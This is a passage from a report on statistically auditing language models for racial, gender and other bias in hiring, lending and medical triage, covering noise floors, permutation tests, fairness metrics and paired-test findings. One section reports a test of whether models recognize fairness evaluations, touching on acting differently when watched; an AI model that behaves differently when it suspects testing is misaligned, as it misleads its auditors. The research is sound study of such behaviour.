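The comparison with the noise floor can go wrong when a test has more than two groups. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft and later corrected it. Their test gives each profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. For each profile, they subtracted the lowest of the six scores from the highest. They then compared the average of these gaps with the average difference between two runs of an identical input. The average gap was about 2.4 times the noise, which they read as substantial disparity.

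The gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers is usually larger than the gap between two numbers, even when all the numbers are random. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.1.

For $k$ scores drawn independently from the same distribution, Morla and colleagues give the expected range $R_k$ as

$$E[R_k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[1 - F(x)^k - (1-F(x))^k\right] dx$$

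Here $F(x)$ is the probability that a score is at most $x$, $F(x)^k$ is the probability that all $k$ scores are at most $x$, and $(1-F(x))^k$ is the probability that all are above $x$. Subtracting the last two from 1 gives the probability that $x$ falls between the lowest and highest scores. Integrating this over all values of $x$ gives the expected distance between those two scores.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected range is 1.128$\sigma$ for two scores and 2.534$\sigma$ for six, a ratio of about 2.25. With a standard deviation of 4 points, scores for the same résumé would on average span 4.5 points over two runs and 10.1 points over six. The early draft's figure of 2.4 is therefore close to the 2.25 expected from a completely unbiased model.

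| Number of groups | Expected range, relative to the difference between two runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem if a tester counts how often the six decisions are not unanimous. Suppose a model says yes to a borderline candidate 10% of the time, whatever the name. The decisions from two runs differ 18% of the time, while those from six runs are not all the same 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often. Comparing one group with one reference group avoids this inflation.

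A tester can correct a range of scores by dividing it by the factor in the table. Morla and colleagues prefer to use the repeated runs to estimate directly how far six scores would spread from noise alone, because real noise may not follow a normal distribution. They do this at each profile's own noise level, because mixing deviations from different profiles could make the noise floor too high and hide a real difference. For example, if repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1 for one profile and 9 for another, the average is 5, but the mixed deviations have a standard deviation of 6.4.

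Across 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, the correction reduced the number above the noise floor from 32 to 10. Most of those ten came from a model that gave nearly the same answer on every run, and when the noise is close to zero, even small differences produce very large ratios. In one case, an average spread of only 1.23 points on a 100-point scale was 17 times the noise. The ratio is useful only for models whose answers vary from run to run.

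### Shuffling the labels

A tester can also check whether the same groups keep scoring higher. If the group label has no effect, the six scores for a profile are equally likely to be matched to the groups in any order. A within-set randomization test therefore shuffles the group labels among the scores for each profile, recalculates the difference between groups, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real labels give a larger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones, the scores probably depend on the group.

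In a hypothetical test, a model scores a man's and a woman's version of ten résumés, and the woman's version scores one or two points higher every time. There are 1,024 ways to keep or swap the two gender labels across the ten résumés, and only two of them produce an average difference as large as the real one: keeping all the labels or swapping them all. The probability of such a result by chance is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. A difference of a point or two might be smaller than the model's usual noise, but it can be detected here because it is consistent.

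With six groups and dozens of profiles, there are too many orders to try them all, so Morla and colleagues use 10,000 random shuffles. If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $m$ the number that give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+m}{1+B}$$

They measure the difference between groups by averaging each group's scores over all profiles and subtracting the lowest average from the highest. The average range within profiles would not work, because shuffling group labels within a profile never changes its highest and lowest scores. The labels have to be shuffled within each profile, because moving scores between profiles would mix differences between strong and weak candidates with differences between groups.

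The range and the randomization test can disagree. The six scores may spread more widely than noise explains without any group consistently scoring higher, or one group may consistently score slightly lower than the rest. The randomization test also doesn't show which group differs from the rest, or by how much, so a tester should report the size of the differences along with the p-value.

### Running many tests

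An audit with several models, tasks and groups involves many tests, and some will look significant by chance. With 34 independent tests of unbiased systems, each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 83%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so their corrected threshold was 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. Results for two models were significant at the ordinary threshold but not at the corrected one. Wang and colleagues divided by 100 and required a p-value below 0.0005. The correction limits the chance of any false alarm, but it can miss real effects.

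Morla and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $i$ with $0.05 \times i/34$. The threshold is 0.0015 for the smallest and 0.0059 for the fourth smallest. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

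Four of the 34 results were significant. The count would have been six under the original plan, which counted some results twice, once for the first 12 profiles and once for all 24. The team changed the plan when it noticed the overlap and reported both counts. A count of significant results in an audit means little unless readers know how many tests the researchers ran and which ones they counted.

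### When the right answer is known

A tester can use the measures so far without knowing which applicants deserve a yes. If the tester does know, for example because a lender has records of who repaid, they can also compare errors between groups. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people who get a yes, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who get one.

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in every group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures departures from it by subtracting the privileged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's:

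$$\text{equal opportunity difference} = \text{TPR}_{\text{disadvantaged}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{privileged}}$$

Equalized odds is stricter and requires the false positive rate to be the same as well.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for work as electricians. Half of the men and a fifth of the women can do the job, perhaps because fewer women have had the chance to train. A screener advances 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones, regardless of sex.

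| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and advanced | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 5 | 8 |
| Total advanced | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those advanced who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

This screener satisfies equalized odds but fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 24/45, or 0.53. Its recommendations are also less reliable for women than for men, because a third of the recommended women can't do the job, compared with a ninth of the recommended men.

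Fixing either problem creates another. If the screener still advanced 16 qualified women but only 2 unqualified women instead of 8, a recommendation would be equally reliable for both sexes. However, the false positive rate would then be 2.5% for women and 10% for men, so an unqualified man would be four times as likely to advance as an unqualified woman. The screener could equalize the selection rates by advancing 45 women, but at most 20 would be qualified.

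No cleverer screener can avoid this conflict unless it makes no mistakes. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with an equation that links the error rates. If $p$ is the share of a group that is qualified, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of those advanced who are qualified, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If two groups have different values of $p$ but the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. They required that a score correspond to the same probability in every group, and that people with the same true outcome get the same average score in every group. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. In the example, even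 a perfect screener would advance 50 men and 20 women, and so fail the four-fifths rule.

This conflict does not arise in a paired test, because every group has the same résumés and therefore the same share of qualified candidates. A system that ignores the cue satisfies all the criteria. With real applicants, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and often also who counts as qualified. If the records used to decide who is qualified rely on ratings by managers who undervalued women, a system with equal error rates will repeat the managers' bias.

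### Equal treatment by a poor screener

A screener that advanced every résumé with an even number of words would do well on nearly all of these measures. Changing the name from Emily Walsh to Lakisha Washington would not affect the result, and with enough applicants the selection and error rates would be about equal across groups. But the screener would be useless to the employer and unfair to every qualified person it rejected. US enforcement agencies would be unlikely to catch it, because they ask for evidence that a selection procedure works only if it has an adverse impact, as Raghavan and Kim explain.

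*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which candidate is better qualified. The researchers started from 186 real job descriptions. For each one, they had two language models write a résumé that met exactly the listed requirements. They made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing one to three required ones. This way they knew which candidate was better qualified without relying on human recruiters, whose judgments may also be biased.

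The models being tested saw two résumés at a time and could choose one or abstain. Castleman and colleagues calculated two measures:

$$\text{criterion validity} = \frac{\text{unequal pairs in which the model chose the better candidate}}{\text{all unequal pairs}}$$

$$\text{discriminant validity} = \frac{\text{equal pairs in which the model abstained}}{\text{all equal pairs}}$$

Each equal pair had the same qualifications in different words, with names or affiliations that suggested different groups. Figures for software engineering jobs from five of the nine models, which date from 2024 and 2025, show how far apart the two measures can be.

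| Model | Criterion validity | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Llama 3.3 70B is one of the best of the five models when judged only by how it treats equally qualified candidates. But it abstains so readily that it often fails to choose a clearly better candidate. A model that always abstained would still get a perfect score for discriminant validity. Gemma 3 12B nearly always chooses the better candidate, but it usually picks someone even when no candidate is better.

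Such a pick is not necessarily discrimination, since the two résumés also differ in wording. Like the flip rate, discriminant validity shows that something irrelevant affected the choice, but not whom it helped. To see which group benefited, the researchers also made the models choose every time and checked whether each group won about half of its comparisons. This measure is closer to the group gap. For pairs with unequal qualifications, they checked whether the models overrated the weaker candidate more often when that candidate came from a particular group. The rates were similar across race and gender.

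Close comparisons were harder. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one 87% or 93% of the time and GPT-5 did so 83% or 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. Most of the errors were abstentions, which a human reviewer could resolve if the employer has one. Real applicants are probably even harder to compare, since criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average when the researchers used anonymized résumés that people had posted online.

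## What paired tests find on race and gender

In paired tests of single decisions, newer language models show small racial and gender gaps or none. Most remaining gaps favor Black applicants and women. Salary estimates are an exception, and some older models give opposite results depending on the task.

### Fourteen models and the same applicants

Gao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison across model generations. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of applicants for each. They gave every model the same instruction, to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. Each model saw one applicant at a time, with the company, job title and location. For gender, the researchers compared men's and women's names within each race, which gave 48,048 pairs per model.

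In these selected results, positive gaps favor White or male names and negative gaps favor Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Flip rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
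| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 was the only one of the 14 models to favor White names and the only one to favor men. Seven of the 13 later models favored Black names after correction for multiple tests, and the other six showed no reliable gap. Nine of the 12 later models with gender results favored women after the same correction.

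A model can be influenced by names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-5.4 mini gave the two names different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5 did, but the differences almost cancelled out. Some of them may be noise.

The GPT-3.5 gap is about as large, in percentage points, as the gap Kline and colleagues found among human employers. But the employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 accepted 91%. In relative terms, a Black name reduced callbacks from employers by about 8% and acceptances by GPT-3.5 by about 2%. However, GPT-3.5 rejected Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more often than White-named ones.

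### What would test the explanation

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. Their hypothesis is that early models picked up a preference for White names from their training text, and that later rounds of post-training pushed models toward favoring minority names and eventually toward neutrality. The 14 models also differ in size, training text and developer, and only one of them dates from 2023.

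A direct test would be to give the same pairs to the base and post-trained versions of one model. If the hypothesis is right, the base version should favor White names and the post-trained version should not. If the base version already favors Black names, the cause must be something other than post-training, perhaps newer training text.

Bone and colleagues used this design to find the shift against older applicants. They also varied race and gender, and they name age as the main source of the inequality they found. Their study shows that post-training can change a model's preferences, but it is not evidence that preferences on race have reversed.

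Testing the hypothesis also requires more models from 2023, and the results for those that other researchers tested do not fit it well. Gaebler and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude Instant, rate applications for teaching jobs. Those models already mostly favored women and minority applicants. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), however, reports less racial and gender bias in newer GPT-4 and Llama models than in older ones. In that study, early Mistral models gave Asian candidates lower scores than White candidates in every type of job.

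### One old model, four different answers

OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, but results on it are still useful because several teams tested it in different ways, which helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work histories, education and skills at random from realistic distributions. Each résumé got one randomly assigned name. Like the field experiments, the study relies on random assignment. It is not strictly a paired test, because no résumé appears under two names.

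GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The overall gap between Black and White applicants was only 0.07 points, because Black women scored above White women while Black men scored below White men. Reporting race and gender separately would have hidden the penalty for Black men.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they affect who passes a cutoff. With a passing score of 80, which about 35% of résumés reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely. Because the model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, an average difference of 0.3 points could mean that 6% of résumés moved by five points, some of them across the cutoff. The team later extended the test to five models. VoxDev's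 *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men.

Keita and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for something else, an estimate of each applicant's annual salary. Together the four studies give these results:

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to produce | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone screen | Favored men by 1.92 percentage points | Favored White names by 2.12 percentage points |
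| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Favored women by 0.45 points | Favored Black women over White women, and White men over Black men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Recommendation from 1 to 5 | Favored women | Favored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | $1,130 (1.4%) higher for men | Differences in 19 of 30 comparisons |

The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but that probably doesn't fully explain their different results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier studies of the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening while the other found none.

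The tasks differ a great deal. Gaebler and colleagues used long applications for teaching jobs, including interview transcripts. Their result held when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow EEOC guidance, or replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Gao and colleagues used short invented profiles for general entry-level work. The pro-White gap in GPT-3.5 and its reversal in later models may therefore be specific to that task.

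The results depend on what the models are asked, most clearly when the question is about salary. Keita and colleagues tested five models in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the men's versions of the résumés, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Even with the stereotyped wording held equal, three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role gave men estimates 1.2% to 1.5% higher.

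A salary estimate is partly a forecast, and women earn less than men in the labor market. A model could therefore give women lower estimates without rating men higher for the job. An employer who used those estimates to set pay would still pass the gap on to new employees.

### Choosing between two candidates

In the studies above, the model judged one applicant at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two applicants. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these results are also dated. Each model read a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. It then saw the same CVs with the names swapped.

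Across 30,690 valid choices in 70 professions, the 22 models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women. The preference was stronger in professions with more women, but it appeared even in male-dominated ones. It disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and used each label equally often for men and women.

The same models showed almost no gender preference when they rated each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women's ratings were negligibly higher on average, and no single model's difference was statistically significant after correction.

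These results are compatible, because forcing a choice between near-equals turns a tiny preference into a large gap. Suppose a model rates every woman 0.01 points above an equally qualified man. Their ratings would be practically identical, but if the model had to choose, it would pick the woman every time. The forced choice is the relevant test if an employer asks a model to pick between two finalists, and the separate ratings are more relevant if everyone above a cutoff gets an interview.

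The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favored that position. The order did not cause the preference for women, because swapping the names put each sex first equally often.

Other comparisons conflict with Rozado's, which found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored women. In *FAIRE* (2025), the same model strongly favored men, with an average rank of 1.11 for men and 1.89 for women, while GPT-4o ranked women above men.

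The largest gaps in favor of White and male names come from search models. Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* simulated the step in which a system finds résumés that match a job. The models favored White-associated names 85% of the time and women's names 11%, according to HR Dive.

### Pain treatment

Paired tests have also been used outside hiring, in medicine. US studies have repeatedly found that racial and ethnic minority patients receive less treatment for pain than White patients do, and Young and Matthews tested whether language models show the same bias. In November 2026 they collected answers from 17 models, some under several settings, about six pain cases they had written and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. They varied the patient's race and sex and compared the answers for each version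 with those for a White man.

Across 58,080 responses, no difference was statistically significant after correction for all 1,386 comparisons. The evidence against a difference is strong for pain ratings. In 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinician-written cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. The evidence is weaker for treatment, where some comparisons could not rule out a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

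Six differences were significant under a looser correction applied within each model. All six favored Black patients and came from cases that stated the patient's race outright. The largest difference in treatment came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which, with its reasoning mode on, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

The choice of model made a far bigger difference for the White male patient. Depending on the model and its settings, between 6% and 93% of responses recommended the high dose for him.

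Such tests can easily mislead. In a pilot, the case notes included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of responses. This left little room for a racial difference to appear, and the pilot found none. Later, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate nearly everyone's pain slightly higher than a White man's. Most of that difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. When the comparison used only the other name, Todd Walsh, the average difference almost disappeared.

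### Rating, deciding and ranking

A fair comparison of question formats has to use the same models and applicants for each format. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) did this with 40,726 requests to five models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K3. It follows up a study of charitable aid by Martin Lukk, in which models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side.

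Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from AgentFairBench. They submitted every profile under 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and used three formats:

- **Rate:** the model gives one application a priority from 1 to 5.
- **Decide:** the model answers yes or no to an interview, a loan or urgent care.
- **Rank:** the model orders four applications, and may give equal ranks.

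Some ranking tests were transparent and showed the same profile under four names. Others were disguised and used four profiles of different quality. Across the disguised tests, each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, so no group ranked higher on average because its applications were stronger.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men, in three domains and three formats. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Lukk's reversal between rating and ranking did not appear in any domain.

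Ratings leaned slightly toward Black applicants, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. Either difference would have been statistically significant if it had been the only one tested. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that this could be a small, real advantage. When they reran the hiring ratings for two models with reasoning switched on, the advantage in those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

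### How much the null results rule out

A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and seeing whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The method can therefore detect large disparities reliably, but this check provides little information about effects below 0.1, the size in dispute.

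The stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every difference larger than a margin the researchers choose beforehand. An ordinary significance test checks only whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If the whole uncertainty range lies inside the margin, the groups count as equivalent by that standard.

Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the effects Lukk had reported, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, their data ruled out a rating difference between Black and White applicants of more than 0.084 points. The first set of rankings was too small to rule out an effect the size of Lukk's, so after seeing that result they collected 12,000 more ranked applications. The combined data ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions.

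The bounds on ratings exclude an effect as large as Lukk's in all three domains, but the bounds on rankings exclude one only in hiring. The smallest ranking effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so in either domain it could have missed a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

### Effects of the test itself

Candidate order also affected the disguised rankings, where the application listed first gained 0.11 positions, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.18. On a common scale, this was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings. However, the uncertainty range for the difference between the two effects included zero, so order may not matter more than demographic group. An employer who always lists candidates alphabetically would give this advantage to surnames early in the alphabet.

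The way a tester distributes the applications can also create a false result. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating prompt, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points. The schedule for that part of the test had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. To measure this recognition, the researchers showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for, once with a list of possible purposes and once without.

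| What the model had seen | Called it a fairness test, with a list | Called it a fairness test, in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

When asked, the models could clearly identify a transparent test. But they were just as likely to label the request a test when the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so they may have been responding to how similar the applications were. The list also prompted this answer. With it, the models labeled 74% of the disguised requests fairness tests, even when those requests involved no comparison between groups.

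These results don't show that a model noticed the test while it was ranking, or that noticing changed its answer. The models gave equal ranks in every transparent test, and also when only the hobby differed. The instructions allowed ties, and equal ranks are the obvious answer for four copies of one application, so the ties need not be an effort to hide a preference.

A transparent side-by-side test that allows ties therefore gives almost no information about how a model would treat applicants who differ. Finding no bias in such a test is weak evidence of fairness, and it isn't evidence of concealment. The problem is smaller for tests that show one applicant at a time, like those of Gao and colleagues. When the models answered in their own words, they never described a request with a single profile as a fairness test, though some often did when they could pick from the list.

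### Whether the studies conflict

Gao and colleagues found significant gaps in most newer models, while Vohra and Ravikiran found none that remained significant after correction. Both studies tested Qwen3.5 397B, which favored Black names by 1.04 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' study. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the five models together favored White names by 0.2 points in hiring decisions, with an uncertainty range from 0.5 points in favor of White names to 0.2 points in favor of Black names.

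Both results could be right. If Qwen favored Black names by a point and the other four models had no preference, the average would be only 0.2 points. Most of the other models in the earlier study were also smaller or older than those in the later one.

The applications also differed. Vohra and Ravikiran had 600 hiring decisions for each racial group, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision. Such a small and precise figure suggests that names hardly ever changed a decision in either direction, probably because most of the 12 résumés were clear acceptances or clear rejections for a given model. Gao and colleagues used thousands of postings, which would have produced many more borderline cases where a name could change the decision.

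The studies also vary in precision. Gao and colleagues could estimate each model's racial gap to within 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect a gap of about 0.5 points in hiring decisions, but only for the five models combined. The pain study could have missed a gap of several points in opioid treatment, so its null result doesn't contradict a one-point gap in hiring.

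Other disagreements are harder to explain. GPT-3.5 favored men in one hiring test and women in two others, and the direction of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bias differed between two studies that both had it compare candidates. Differences in prompts may explain some of this. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates, far larger than any gap Gao and colleagues found with bare prompts.

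In paired tests with short prompts and name cues, recent models rarely disadvantage Black applicants or women in yes-or-no decisions and ratings. An employer can't assume that the same model will behave this way with a longer prompt, a salary question or a forced choice.

### One point over a million applications

Suppose a system screens a million applications, half from men and half from women, and selects women for interviews at a rate one percentage point lower. Women then get 5,000 fewer interviews than they would at the men's rate. If the disadvantaged group made up only a tenth of applicants, it would get 1,000 fewer.

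A gap of one percentage point is much more serious for applicants when the system rejects nearly everyone. If it invites 50% of men and 49% of women, women lose one interview in 50, and the impact ratio is 0.98. If it invites 5% of men and 4% of women, women lose one interview in five, and the ratio is 0.8, exactly the four-fifths threshold.

The net figure also leaves out people whose losses are offset by someone else's gains. In a million applications, half of them from White applicants, GPT-5.4 mini's racial gap of 0.14 points would mean about 700 fewer interviews for White applicants. At the model's flip rate of 7.4%, about 74,000 of the million applicants would have received a different answer under a name associated with the other race, although an unknown share of those changes would be noise.

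## Testing what agents do as well as what they answer

Most of the tests described so far examine a single answer from a model, such as a rating, a decision or a ranking. An agent also acts on its answer, often after several smaller steps such as searching, summarizing or asking for documents. Two applicants can receive equally favorable comments and still end up with different results.

### How similar answers become different actions

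One cause is a cutoff that falls between two nearly equal scores. Something similar happens inside the model, which calculates a probability for each possible next word. If the probability of "yes" is 51% with one name and 49% with another, a system that always picks the more likely of "yes" and "no" will invite the first applicant and reject the second.

Another cause is parsing, the step in which ordinary software extracts a decision from the model's text. If the software checks whether the reply begins with "Advance", then "Advance, with strong references" counts as a yes, while "I would advance her once we have her references" counts as a no. If the model hedges more often about women, the agent would reject more of them, even though a human reader would consider both replies favorable.

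Small differences in the text from one step can also affect later steps. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four older models write nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a closing one about how well the applicant suited the job. The facts and the average tone hardly changed with the name, but the closing sentence did vary, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When a language model then made hiring judgments from the summaries, this variation made its decisions less stable, without consistently favoring any group. The summaries almost never contained the applicant's name, so a tester who examined only the judging step would usually have had no name to swap.

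An agent can also treat people differently before it decides anything. If it asks Black applicants for an extra reference twice as often as it asks White applicants, but approves both groups at the same rate, a comparison of decisions shows no gap even though Black applicants waited longer and did more work on average.

### What to record during a run

A tester who saves every step of an agent's run can compare groups at each of them. These are hypothetical examples from a hiring system:

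| Point in the run | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search ranks a résumé that mentions a "chairman" 40th, and the same résumé with "chairwoman" 90th |
| Information request | The agent asks for proof of a degree more often when the applicant has a Hispanic name |
| Tool call | The agent looks up the former employers of older applicants but not of younger ones |
| Score | The man's version gets 74 and the woman's version 71 |
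| Final action | The agent invites one version and rejects the other |

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) found that gendered wording shifted search rankings more in French, Spanish and German, where grammar marks gender, than in English and Dutch. Differences can also arise before the search, when software reads the résumés. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, suggests checking whether this software loses different information from different document styles or languages.

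Once one step differs, later steps often differ too, because the agent is working with different information. To find the source, a tester can replay a saved run and change the name at only one step. Saved steps can also reveal differences that later disappear. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) describes teams of clinical agents in which differences by patient sex can appear during the discussion but not in the final decision.

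### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to test whether group differences grow as a model's task becomes more like an agent's. In hiring, the model decides whether to advance an applicant and gives a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approves or refuses a loan and picks one of five interest-rate tiers. In medical triage, it decides whether to escalate a case and rates its urgency from 1 to 5. The profiles are invented, and each comes in six versions, with names typical of White, Black and Hispanic men and women.

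The team tested each profile under up to five conditions, which differ only in an instruction at the end of the prompt. The last column shows the spread of Claude Haiku's hiring scores across the six names, divided by the spread expected from noise alone in six scores. A value of 1 means that noise would explain all of the spread.

| Condition | What the prompt asks for | Spread relative to noise |
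|---|---|---|
| Direct | An immediate decision | 0.98 |
| Length control | A decision, with instructions as long as those for reasoning | 0.96 |
| Reasoning | Step-by-step thinking before the decision | 1.02 |
| Panel | A debate between an advocate and a skeptical reviewer, then a consensus | 0.99 |
| Information request | A decision, with the option to ask for one more fact first | 0.88 |

The team collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Haiku and Llama ran in all three domains under all five conditions. The reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only the direct and panel prompts in hiring.

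Four results remained significant after correction, all of them in hiring. They came from Sonnet and Llama with the direct prompt, and from Sonnet and Fable with the panel prompt. In each, White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group.

The evidence that White men in particular score lower is weaker than the evidence that the names make some difference, because the researchers identified the lowest group only after seeing the results. In a fifth hiring result, from Haiku with the reasoning prompt, Black men scored lowest, 4.54 points below the top group. This was the largest gap in the study, but it narrowly missed significance. Each group had only five names, so the effect could also come from particular names.

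Morla and colleagues checked the ordering on a second set of 12 hiring profiles, and White men again came last overall. They put the probability of White men coming last in both sets by chance at 0.028, or one in 36. That figure assumes someone had predicted in advance that White men would come last. The chance that the same group, whichever it was, would come last both times is one in six.

The differences did not grow steadily as the prompts asked for more deliberation. The main exception was Llama in lending, where the spread rose from 0.88 times the noise with the panel prompt to 2.40 times with the information-request prompt. But Llama's scores barely varied between identical runs, which makes that ratio unreliable, and no group consistently did better. The study could still have missed a moderate effect. With 24 profiles, it had a 98% chance of detecting a shift in one group's scores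 if the shift was 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but only a 66% chance if it was 0.5.

There was also no reliable difference between groups in how often agents asked for more information. In hiring, Haiku asked for more information about Black women in 10 of 60 runs, about White men in 6 and about White women in 5. Differences this large would often arise by chance.

Every condition in AgentFairBench is a single model call, although the conditions' names suggest more. One model plays both sides of the panel in one reply, no tools run, and when the model requests information, it receives none. The benchmark therefore shows how models decide when a prompt describes a more elaborate process, but not how an agent behaves when it carries one out. The profiles also don't signal age.

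The lending and triage results are also weaker than the hiring results. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loan applications and 36% of those meant to be clear refusals, which left less room for a name to change the outcome. A clinician who reviewed the triage profiles objected that clinicians use triage to decide how soon to see patients, not whether to turn them away.

### Grading call-center workers

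*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) examines decisions about people who already have a job. The "agent" in the title is a human call-center worker. Some employers use language models to grade workers' calls, and the grades can affect pay and promotion.

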